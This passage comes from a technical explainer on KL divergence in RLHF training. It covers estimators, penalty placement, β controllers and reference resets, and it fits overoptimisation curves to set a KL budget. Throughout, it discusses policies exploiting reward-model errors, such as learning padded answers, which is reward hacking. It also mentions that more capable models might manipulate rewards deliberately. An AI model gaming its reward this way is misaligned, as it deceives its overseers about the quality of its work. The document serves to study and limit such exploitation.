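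Li and colleagues show how quickly such weights can become less effective. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on samples from a copy with its initial parameters and corrected the updates with per-token weights. By step 11 the effective sample size was less than half the batch size, and training began to depart from a run with fresh samples. They also report collapses that did not show up in the KL measured on the old copy's text. To separate staleness from engine error, they score each token a third time, using the old parameters in the training engine. The difference between this score and the sampler's is the engine error, which stayed roughly constant in their runs. The difference between this score and the current policy's is the effect of the updates, which grew.

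Discarding responses distorts the sample in a similar way. If a program drops responses that reach the length limit or have low rewards, the measured divergence applies only to the responses that remain.

Mask errors are easy to miss because they produce no divergence while the policy and reference are identical. If padding tokens have a log-ratio of zero, including them pulls a per-token average toward zero. Including retrieved text can push k1 up or down, because the policy did not sample that text. A related error occurs if the program decodes a response to text and then tokenizes it again. The new tokens may differ from those the policy sampled, and the policy may assign them very low probability. Li and colleagues avoid this by passing the original token IDs from the sampler to the trainer.

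When responses get longer, the average divergence per token can fall even though the total per response rises. For example, if responses grow from 100 to 500 tokens and their total divergence rises from 5 to 10 nats, the average per token falls from 0.05 to 0.02 nats. A developer who tracked only the average would think the policy was returning to the reference. The opposite can happen when responses get shorter. Plotting the divergence by position shows whether the policy has changed throughout the response or only in part of it, such as the opening sentences.

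A program that mistakenly loads the pretrained model as the reference, instead of the demonstration-tuned model, will report a large divergence from the start of training. If it mistakenly scores the responses with the current policy twice, it will report zero divergence throughout.

A gradually moving reference is harder to spot than one that is periodically reset, because the KL curve levels off instead of dropping to zero. Zhang and Ba replace the fixed reference with a running average of the policy's weights. They recommend updating it every ten steps and keeping 99% of the old average each time, so it trails the policy by roughly 1,000 steps. This may be a good way to train, and it improved their results on mathematics and search tasks. But as with periodic resets, the KL to this reference doesn't measure the policy's total movement.

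### What to log

For every batch, developers should log the average k1 per response, without clipping it, and its standard error. They should also log per-token k3, the average of r over the sampled tokens, the response length and the number of tokens scored. An average r that stays away from 1 suggests a mismatch between sampling and scoring, though rare tokens can also keep it below 1 when the divergence is large. If separate engines do the sampling and the training, developers should also log the mean and maximum gap between them and the age of the sampler's weights.

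It's worth taking a cleaner measurement every few hundred steps by sampling fresh responses from the current policy to a set of held-out prompts and estimating the divergence from the original reference with the Rao–Blackwell estimator. The prompts, temperature and length limit should stay the same for the whole run. The name of each logged quantity should include the estimator, the reference and whether the value is a total or a per-token average, because the label "kl" alone doesn't specify any of these.

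## Using the divergence as a penalty

Developers who penalise the divergence train the policy p to maximise

J(p) = E[R(y)] − β · KL(p ‖ q).

The penalty replaces the proxy reward R(y) for a response y with R(y) − β · (log p(y) − log q(y)), where p is the policy and q is the reference. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the subtracted term is β times the KL divergence, so the weight β is the number of reward points subtracted per nat of divergence. If β is 0.05, a response that the policy writes 20 times as often as the reference loses about 0.15 points, because log 20 is about 3.

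### The optimal policy

The best policy under this objective has a simple formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which keeps the probabilities adding up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to p(y) to zero gives

R(y) − β · (log p(y) − log q(y) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for p(y) gives

p*(y) = q(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

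where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A short proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) confirms that this is the maximum. Substituting the formula back into the objective gives J(p) = β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest when p equals p*.

The optimal policy is therefore the reference with each response reweighted by exp(R/β). For two responses a and b,

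p*(a)/p*(b) = q(a)/q(b) · exp((R(a) − R(b))/β).

Suppose the reference policy gives a concise answer to a cooking question 99% of the time and a padded one 1% of the time, and the reward model scores the padded answer one point higher.

| β | Odds of padding multiplied by | Padded answers | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 2.09 |
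| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.56 |

Halving β squares the multiplier, so a modest change in β can turn a rare exploit into the usual response. An exploit that the reference policy produces once in a million samples would make up half of the trained policy's responses if it scored 13.8 × β higher than everything else. At a β of 0.05, that gap is 0.69 points, which means the reward model predicts that labellers would prefer the exploit only about two times in three.

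Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, and a response that the reference could never write stays impossible.

### The Bayesian reading

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, exp(R/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. The reward is nearly conclusive evidence when β is small, but the posterior stays close to the prior when β is large.

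This reading explains why a penalty would be useful even if the reward captured human preferences exactly. Without the penalty, the optimal policy writes only the highest-scoring response, or splits its probability among several that tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that a perfect reward would not prevent it. With the penalty, the optimal policy spreads its probability over a range of responses.

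The reading also separates two kinds of failure. The posterior may be the wrong target because the reward misrepresents what people want, or training may fail to reach a good target. Reward exploitation is the first kind. If the reward model scores padded responses too highly, that evidence is wrong, and a larger β reduces its weight without correcting it.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also describes where training would end if it converged. Real runs usually stop well before that, so a run without a penalty doesn't have to collapse. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert shows a run of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with β set to zero. The reward climbed while the divergence rose and then fluctuated, which he calls a healthy shape.

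### A fixed β or a controller

A value of β means little without the scale of the reward, because only the ratio R/β enters the formula. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the scale by normalising their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the reference's responses. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compared human ratings of policies trained with different values of β. Values of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best were around 0.01 to 0.02, though these numbers don't transfer to a reward with a different scale.

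To make runs with different random seeds comparable, Ziegler and colleagues sometimes chose a target divergence and adjusted β after each batch:

e = (KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

With a target of 8 nats, a reading of 8.8 raises β by 1%. A reading of 12 raises it by 2%, the most the clip allows, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates.

This slowness can let the policy overshoot the target before the controller raises β again. While the divergence is below 80% of the target, β shrinks by 2% per update, so a policy that takes 100 updates to reach that level arrives with β at about 13% of its initial value. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run in which the controller started β at 0.05 and the reward began to fall midway, which the paper attributes to the policy having moved so far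 that the penalty dominated the reward. Logging β and the size of the penalty beside the reward is useful because a developer could otherwise mistake such a fall for a failure of the policy.

A controller doesn't guarantee that a run ends at its target divergence. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* used one with initial weights between 0.2 and 0.4, and still needed a rule to discard runs that ended above 20.

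According to Lambert, most developers have since gone back to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty, and Hugging Face's training library has deleted its adaptive controller. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a penalty may also achieve little more than stopping early would, citing Gao and colleagues, who found that a penalty increased proxy reward per nat but did not increase true reward.

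### In the reward or in the loss

PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward. GRPO adds it to the loss, the quantity the training program differentiates to compute each update. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, says this avoids complicating the calculation of each response's weight.

Subtracting the penalty from the reward complicates GRPO's normalisation. Suppose all four answers to a maths problem are correct, each earning a reward of 1, and their log-ratios are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a β of 0.001, the penalised rewards run from 0.999 down to 0.996. GRPO would subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, giving weights from +1.34 to −1.34. The penalty would then have as much influence as a real difference in correctness, however small β was.

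But moving the penalty to the loss creates a different problem. The KL divergence depends on the policy in two ways: the policy determines which responses turn up, and it determines the log-ratio of each. For an unbiased estimator k, the gradient (the direction and rate at which the divergence changes as the weights change) therefore has two terms:

∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log p].

Putting k in the loss gives only the first term of the gradient, because the program treats the samples as fixed, while putting it in the reward gives only the second. For k1, the plain log-ratio, the first term averages to zero, so k1 gives the whole gradient in the reward and none of it in the loss.

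In the earlier two-token example, the policy starts with A 90% of the time and the reference 50% of the time. The table gives the average gradient with respect to A's logit, the number that sets its probability. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive value pulls the policy back toward the reference. The last column summarises the training runs in *A Comedy of Estimators*.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Effect on the policy | Training runs |
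|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.198 | Correct pull toward the reference | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | No pull | Often unstable |
| k2 in the loss | 0.198 | Correct pull toward the reference | Not tested |
| k3 in the reward | −0.202 | Push away from the reference | Collapsed |
| k3 in the loss | 0.400 | Pull set by the forward KL | Stable, but lower scores |

k3 in the reward pushes the wrong way because k3 is never negative. The policy writes B too rarely, and B has by far the larger k3, so B gets the larger penalty and becomes rarer still. k1 is negative for B and so gives it a bonus.

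*A Comedy of Estimators* trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset of competition problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. With k3 in the reward, every run collapsed partly or completely. With k1 in the loss, several runs became unstable, including every Llama run except the one with a β of 0.1. According to the paper, this is probably because a term with an average of zero still adds noise. The stable runs performed about as well as runs with no penalty. A run with k1 in the loss has a nonzero β and a KL term, so it can look penalised even though nothing holds the policy near the reference.

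After 250 steps at a β of 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss on every task. Qwen's average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain. Llama's gains were 16% and 4%. The paper attributes these gains to the unbiased gradient. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because the same β gives penalties of different strength in the two setups (0.198 against 0.400 in the example), and a lower β gave better results in both.

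Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain why k3 restrains the policy when used in the loss. k1 contributes nothing there, so the entire restraining effect comes from r − 1, the correction that k3 adds to reduce noise, where r is the reference's probability divided by the policy's. Doubling this correction would leave the estimate unbiased but double the penalty.

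The error may be harmless while the policy stays close to the reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with a β of 0.001, using k3 in the loss gave similar reward to the correct gradient at each level of divergence. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. The initial divergence was much larger, and using k3 in the loss did little to reduce it.

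In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that k2 in the loss gives the same gradient as k1 in the reward when the samples are fresh. They also show that k3 in the loss weights responses incorrectly. The weight should be proportional to the response's log-ratio, but k3 uses 1 − r, where r is the reference's probability for the response divided by the policy's. For a response that the policy has made 1,000 times as likely as the reference did, the correct value is 6.9, but k3 gives 0.999 and cannot exceed 1. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the correct value, on responses that training has made much more common, which is where a learned exploit would appear. For a response that has become 1,000 times less likely, k3 gives −999 instead of −6.9, which can destabilise training.

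These results favour k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss, but they may not hold for long reasoning. A penalty on the whole response penalises each token for its own divergence and that of every later token. Zhang and Ba argue that including the later tokens doesn't help when the reasoning is long and the reward reliable, and they penalise each token only for its own divergence. Tang and Munos show that this per-token penalty omits part of the gradient of the whole-response divergence, so it is a different objective. The MATH runs in *A Comedy of Estimators* capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which is too short to test Zhang and Ba's argument.

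*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps k3 in the loss but multiplies it by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older policy that sampled it. Differentiating this product supplies the missing term for each token.

A developer can test a penalty by starting from a checkpoint that has already moved away from the reference, setting every reward to zero and training. If the penalty works, the divergence should fall. Tang and Munos ran a version of this test on a toy policy with 100 possible outputs. When they put k1 in the loss, the divergence rose.

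### Which reference to penalise

With a frozen reference, the penalty weighted by β discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model throughout training. Some developers find this too restrictive for long runs and periodically replace the reference with the current policy. Liu and colleagues do this in ProRL, a method for prolonged training, and report that it solved the performance problems that led others to drop the penalty.

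Resetting the reference weakens the penalty more than it may appear to. If training converges before the first reset, the new reference is q · exp(R/β). Converging again multiplies this by exp(R/β) a second time, which gives the optimum for β/2. After five such rounds, the policy is the optimum for β/5.

In the padding example with a β of 0.5, the share of padded answers is 6.9% after one round and 99.6% after five. The divergence from the latest reference never exceeds 0.42 nats at the end of a round, but the divergence from the original reference reaches 4.56 nats after the fifth. Real rounds stop before convergence, so the effect is usually smaller but in the same direction. A moving-average reference, like the one Zhang and Ba use, also relaxes the penalty, but gradually.

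Other methods penalise divergence from the policy that generated the samples. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) did this when training small models from scratch, where there was no meaningful starting model. Without the penalty, its GRPO baseline collapsed when rewards were sparse. Zhang uses the sampling policy as the reference for language-model agents, so the method doesn't need a separate frozen model. Such a penalty limits how far the policy moves from the recent sampling policy, but over many updates the policy can still move any distance from where it began.

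### Who still uses a penalty

Developers who publish their training recipes disagree about using the divergence as a penalty. The entries for GLM-5, Kimi and TMax are based on Lambert's account. Lambert helped develop TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal.

| System | Penalty to an earlier model | Reported reason or result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kept, with a strength that varies by domain | A weak penalty or none can work better in domains such as mathematics |
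| ProRL | Kept, with periodic resets | Prevents overfitting and keeps long runs stable |
| DAPO | Dropped | Long reasoning requires moving far from the start |
| GLM-5 | Dropped | Faster improvement |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | None, and no reference policy | No reason reported |
| TMax | Dropped | A small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered reward |

The objective printed in a paper doesn't show whether the run used a penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, includes the KL term in its formula but lists the term's coefficient, β, as 0.0 in its settings.

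A very small β can also amount to almost no penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* used 0.001 for language models trained on school maths problems. If a correct answer earns one point, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1,000), so the penalty has practically no influence on how often the policy is right. It still affects how the policy divides probability among correct answers, and it can slow the policy's movement towards the optimum.

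Lambert gives two reasons for the decline. First, automatic checks are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models, so developers have less need to keep the trained model near the starting model. Second, in agents that take many turns, the pressing problem is divergence from the sampling policy, caused by stale samples and mismatches between the sampling and training engines. TMax had no instabilities below five turns, but they increased beyond ten. Newer methods exclude tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the sampling and training policies.

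Penalising divergence from an earlier model can also stabilise training on stale samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned an arithmetic puzzle from samples up to 20 updates old. Training was stable with a β of 0.005 and either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but unstable without a penalty.

Some automatic checks are easy to fool, though, so using a recipe designed for maths answers in agent training may remove the penalty where it would still be useful.

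### How the penalty changes the diagnostic

With a fixed β, the divergence can rise when the policy finds a new way to gain reward. A controller that adjusts β to hold the divergence near a target removes this signal, so a developer has to watch β instead.

In the padding example, a β of 0.2 holds the divergence at 2.09 nats when padding earns one extra point. If the policy learns a kind of padding that earns two extra points and is equally rare under the reference, the controller has to double β to 0.4 to hold the divergence at the same level. The KL curve may show only a brief bump.

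At the optimum, β equals the proxy reward that the policy could gain from one more nat of divergence. A sustained rise in β at constant divergence therefore means that an additional nat would gain more proxy reward than before. The cause may be exploitation, a real improvement, or a change in the reward's scale after the developers retrained the reward model. Reading some of the policy's responses is the quickest way to tell.

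When developers reset the reference policy, they also reset the measured divergence. If they drop the penalty, training no longer requires the reference, so they may stop logging the divergence, although the OLMo run that Lambert shows still logged it.

A penalised run also needs separate logs for the proxy reward, the penalty and their difference, because the difference can stay flat while the proxy reward and the divergence both climb.

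### When conservative training may backfire

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a policy kept close to its reference in one stage of training was more likely to exploit the reward in the next, the opposite of what developers often assume. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with direct preference optimisation, which has its own β for holding the model near a reference, at β values of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. They then trained each version by reinforcement learning on maths problems, with the average score of three small reward models as the proxy and the accuracy of the final answer as the true reward.

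They measured damage by dividing the proxy and true rewards by their respective starting values, then adding up how far the proxy exceeded the true reward over the run. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 from the least to the most conservative version, and exploitation also began earliest in the most conservative one. The researchers attribute this to conservative training narrowing the range of responses, which leaves later training with fewer ways to improve, so it concentrates on the reward models' errors.

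The evidence for this is weak. Three values fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six. The second-stage penalty also grew with β, so the experiment changed two things at once. The measured randomness of the three models' outputs was nearly identical before the second stage, at about 0.81 to 0.82, which gives little support to the idea that one model had narrowed. The proxy reward was below the true reward for most of training by the paper's own measure. In the least conservative run, the difference reached minus three million, probably because a starting reward was close to zero. The damage totals ignore every period when the difference was negative.

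The idea is still worth testing with more models and with the second-stage penalty held constant. Each of the three versions serves as its own reference in that stage, so the starting divergence is zero for all of them and doesn't show which would be easier to push into exploitation.

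## How true reward changes as the divergence grows, and how to set a budget

A KL budget is a limit on the divergence, chosen in advance, at which developers stop or review a run. To choose one, they need to know how the true reward changes as the policy moves away from the reference. Several teams have measured this, and in most of their results the true reward rises quickly at first, levels off, and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

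### Early measurements

Stiennon and colleagues produced an early version of this curve from human judgments. They varied the penalty weight so that the policies ended at different divergences, and saw summaries improve and then get worse as they optimised harder. One policy reached a divergence of 250 on a task that called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens.

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) also used a cheaper test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparison data in half and trained a reward model on each half. Then they trained policies against the first model and scored the responses with the second. The two models' scores agreed closely early in training, but later the first model's scores were higher, which suggests that the policies were exploiting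 errors specific to that model. Bai, Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the test misses any error both models share.

The same team noticed that the proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. They explain this by the fact that a small change to the policy's probabilities changes the average reward in proportion to its size, while the divergence grows with the square of its size. In the earlier two-token example, moving the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.51 gives a divergence of 0.0002 nats, and moving it to 0.52 gives 0.0008. Doubling the gain in reward therefore roughly quadruples the divergence. Bai and colleagues guessed that this square-root relationship might even be an upper limit on the reward a policy can reach at a given divergence.

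### The gold-reward experiment

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human labels by treating the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the true reward. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier work on training models to follow instructions.

The team generated pairs of responses to the same prompts and used the gold model to label 100,000 of them, marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back 10,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, either by best-of-n sampling or by PPO with no KL penalty, and tracked the gold score. They shifted the scores so the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

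Two formulas fitted the gold score R well. With d as the square root of the divergence, they are

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α and β are coefficients fitted to the measurements, with different values for each method and each reward model. This β is unrelated to the penalty weight that has the same symbol. A larger α means a larger initial gain. In the reinforcement learning formula, it is the true reward at a divergence of 1 nat. A larger β means that the gains shrink faster and the fall begins sooner.

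The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula than for the reinforcement learning formula. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several others on their full set of curves, and then checked that fits to the early part of a run extrapolated to the later part. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but the resulting formula extrapolates much worse.

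### Where the curve peaks

The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

d* = exp(α/β − 1).

Substituting this back into the formula gives a true reward of βd* at the peak.

For example, suppose α = 0.9 and β = 0.3 (made-up values, not from the paper). Then d* = exp(2) ≈ 7.4, which corresponds to a divergence of about 55 nats, and the true reward there is about 2.2.

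| Divergence (nats) | Multiple of the peak's divergence | True reward | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.25 | 1.88 | 85% |
| 27 | 0.5 | 2.11 | 95% |
| 55 | 1 | 2.22 | 100% |
| 109 | 2 | 2.05 | 92% |
| 218 | 4 | 1.36 | 61% |
| 403 | 7.4 | 0 | 0% |

The percentages are the same for any positive α and β, because the share of the peak gain is x(1 − log x), where x is d/d*. If the formula holds, a developer who stops at half the peak's divergence loses only 5% of the possible gain. Training too long can lose more than stopping too early. Stopping at a quarter of the peak's divergence loses 15%, while training to four times the peak's divergence loses 39%.

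The KL divergence at which true reward peaks grows exponentially with the ratio of α to β. If a better reward model lowered β from 0.3 to 0.25, the peak would move from 55 to 181 nats, and the true reward at the peak would rise from 2.2 to 3.4.

### What moves the peak

Overoptimisation was milder with larger proxy reward models. As the proxy grew, the fitted β fell smoothly while α hardly changed in the reinforcement learning runs, so true reward peaked at a larger KL divergence and reached a higher value.

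More comparison data also helped, though less predictably. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four epochs on the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, but training for one epoch on four times as many improved it substantially.

Policy size mattered less than expected. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher score. Two sizes are not enough to establish a general rule, but if the result holds more widely, developers could calibrate a budget on a small policy and apply it to a larger one trained against the same reward model.

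Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both while the gold score rose and while it fell. Without a penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, because each update starts from the previous policy, while the divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. The two methods looked more alike in plots of gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. A budget of 10 nats would therefore be generous for best-of-n but may be very tight for PPO.

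Adding a KL penalty did not raise the curve, so it acted like early stopping. The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

Other changes to the training method may do more than stop the policy early. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalised the size of the gradient instead of the divergence. This favours policies whose reward would change little if their weights changed slightly, and they argue that reward models are more accurate for such policies. In their tests on human-preference rewards, the gradient penalty achieved a higher win rate than a KL penalty, as judged by a GPT model. A KL budget calibrated with one method may therefore be too strict or too loose for the other.

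### Limits of the gold-reward experiment

The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, so it misses any gap between the gold model and what people want. In one of the paper's best-of-n examples, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the 12-million-parameter proxy ranked "A sponge" highest, which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 samples, it ranked an answer about tornadoes highest, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it ranked an answer about potholes highest, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. Results for single prompts are thus much noisier than the averaged curves, and the gold model also makes mistakes.

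The proxies and the gold model also had the same architecture, and their errors may be correlated differently from those of a reward model trained on human labels. The reported experiments used only instruction-following tasks, although the team saw similar-looking results in web browsing. They mostly kept PPO's default settings.

They also note that their policies were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and that more capable models might break the trend. The policies were versions of GPT-3, so this caveat matters more for 2026 models. A policy that finds a new exploit halfway through a run could lose true reward abruptly, and a smooth curve fitted to the first half would not predict the drop.

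### Retraining the reward model in stages

Developers can collect new comparisons on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model, which makes it more accurate on the kind of text the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose a run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a newly trained reward model for each. If α and β stay the same in every stage and the distances add up, each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is

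d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The last term is the gain from retraining. In the illustration, splitting the run into four stages would add 0.3 × 7.4 × log 4 = 3.1 to the 2.2 that a single stage achieves. The formula can't hold for every k, since reward would then grow without limit as stages were added, and the paper says it should break down when the stages become too short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of retraining with a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled new responses to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimisation shrank each round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, gold scores turned negative beyond about 200 nats. When the policy restarted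 from the demonstration-tuned model each round, gold scores in the last round stayed positive even at high divergence.

Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than those trained on only the latest round. Restarting the policy each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover if they had already overoptimised. The formula assumes that each stage continues from the last, so its prediction applies only if developers stop each stage early enough to avoid overoptimisation.

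Some human evidence also supports retraining. Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings and the same number of comparisons. The first policy's reward model was trained only on the original data, and the second's on a mixture that included responses from newer policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

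In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They tested this method and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on Reddit summaries with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, training each combination with seven penalty weights. In place of a gold score, they used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones.

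The formula d(α − β log d) fitted these win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula with a constant added, fitted about as well as the logarithmic one. The data therefore support measuring distance by the square root of the divergence, but they don't show which formula is right. The choice of formula matters for a budget because two curves that agree on the measured range can peak at different divergences when a developer extrapolates them.

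Many runs peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse as the divergence grew. Smaller models overoptimised sooner, and the 1-billion-parameter model did so almost immediately. This may be consistent with the earlier finding that policy size hardly mattered, despite the apparent conflict, because the policy in direct preference methods is also the reward model, and larger reward models overoptimise less.

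### An upper limit on the gain

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved a limit much like the one Bai and colleagues had guessed. If the true rewards of the reference's responses to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy whose divergence is at most K nats can raise the average true reward by at most σ√(2K).

The proof uses a result from the derivation of the optimal policy. With a penalty weight of 1, the average reward minus the divergence can never exceed log Z, which is the logarithm of the average of exp(reward) over the reference's responses. Apply this to the quantity t(R − μ), where R is the true reward and t is any positive number:

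t · gain − K ≤ log E[exp(t(R − μ))].

The average on the right is over the reference's responses. For a bell curve, the right-hand side equals t²σ²/2, so

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This is true for every positive t, and the right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), so their sum is σ√(2K).

At 2 nats the limit is 2σ, and at 8 nats it is 4σ. Best-of-n comes close to the limit when it selects by the true reward. For example, best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.8 nats, which gives a limit of 1.92σ, and the best of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77σ above the mean. Reinforcement learning against a proxy can fall far short. In the illustrative curve, the gain at 55 nats is 2.2σ, while the limit is 10.4σ, so the limit is too loose to serve as a budget for reinforcement learning.

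The result also depends on rewards following a bell curve. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores for four prompts and found that all four distributions had a longer tail of bad responses. This is probably harmless, because the proof mainly requires very high rewards to be rare. Heavy-tailed errors in the reward, which a later section covers, violate that condition.

### How the limit depends on the amount of preference data

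The divergence is only one constraint on the gain. A policy also can't pick out good responses unless the preference data contain information about them. If developers collect M comparisons, those comparisons cover at most 2M responses. In the paper's model, each response has an independent reward, so the data reveal nothing about any other response. For a given prompt, the policy can at best choose the highest-reward response among the relevant ones that the comparisons cover. The best of N draws from a bell curve is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean on average, so this second limit grows with √log M. The tighter of the two limits applies, and the gain is therefore roughly proportional to

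√min(log M, K).

The paper also constructs datasets and policies that reach this limit to within a constant factor, so the budget K should grow in proportion to log M. In the simplest version, ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. The result doesn't give the budget itself, because that depends on how much the data for one prompt reveal about responses to other prompts, which developers don't know in advance.

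The theory explains why the true reward stops rising but not why it falls. Its constructions use the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the data. Optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the true reward on average. But real reward models have systematic errors as well as missing information.

To test the dependence on M, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then measured the highest gold reward they could reach by optimising against it on 128 new prompts. They optimised in two ways, by best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples and by reweighting a fixed set of sampled responses according to the optimal-policy formula from the previous section.

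| Labels | Proxy size | R² for √log M | R² for √M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.6B | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Exact | 4B | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Noisy | 0.6B | 0.95 | 0.77–0.78 |
| Noisy | 1.7B | 0.95–0.96 | 0.73–0.74 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but the evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. With the smallest proxy and exact labels, √log M had an R² of 0.992 and log M had 0.990, where R² is the share of the variation between reward models that the fitted curve explains. With the same proxy and noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones, log M fitted slightly better. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, statistical tests did favour √log M.

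The experiment also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may have come from the greater variety of prompts, so a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less.

The team did not train any policies by reinforcement learning and left that, along with tests on human preferences, to future work. By the standard formula, even best-of-8,192 has a divergence of only about 8 nats, well below the levels that reinforcement learning often reaches. More data probably supports a larger budget in reinforcement learning too, but ten times the data may not add the same 2.3 nats.

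### Setting a budget

No formula gives the KL budget in nats, so developers have to measure how true reward changes with divergence in their own setup. They can use a small calibration run. The policy can be smaller than the final one, but the reward model, prompts, algorithm, response length and sampling temperature should match the full run as closely as possible. They should measure divergence from the original reference, as a total per response.

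The calibration run should continue until the true reward has clearly fallen, because a curve fitted only to the rising part gives a poor estimate of the peak. Developers should save checkpoints at roughly equal steps in d, for example at KL divergences of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats. People, or a model considerably stronger than the reward model, then compare each checkpoint's responses with the reference's on prompts that training did not use. The reward model must never have trained on these judgments. A second reward model trained on held-out comparisons is a cheaper substitute, but it may share the first one's errors.

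A win rate w can be converted to the scale of a reward model with log(w/(1 − w)). A win rate of 50% becomes 0, and one of 70% becomes 0.85. Dividing the reinforcement learning formula by d gives

R/d = α − β log d,

so developers can plot R/d against log d and fit a straight line. The line's intercept is α and its slope is −β. They should leave out the earliest checkpoints, where the formula fails. If the points bend away from a straight line, the formula doesn't describe the run, and it is safer to read the peak directly from the measurements.

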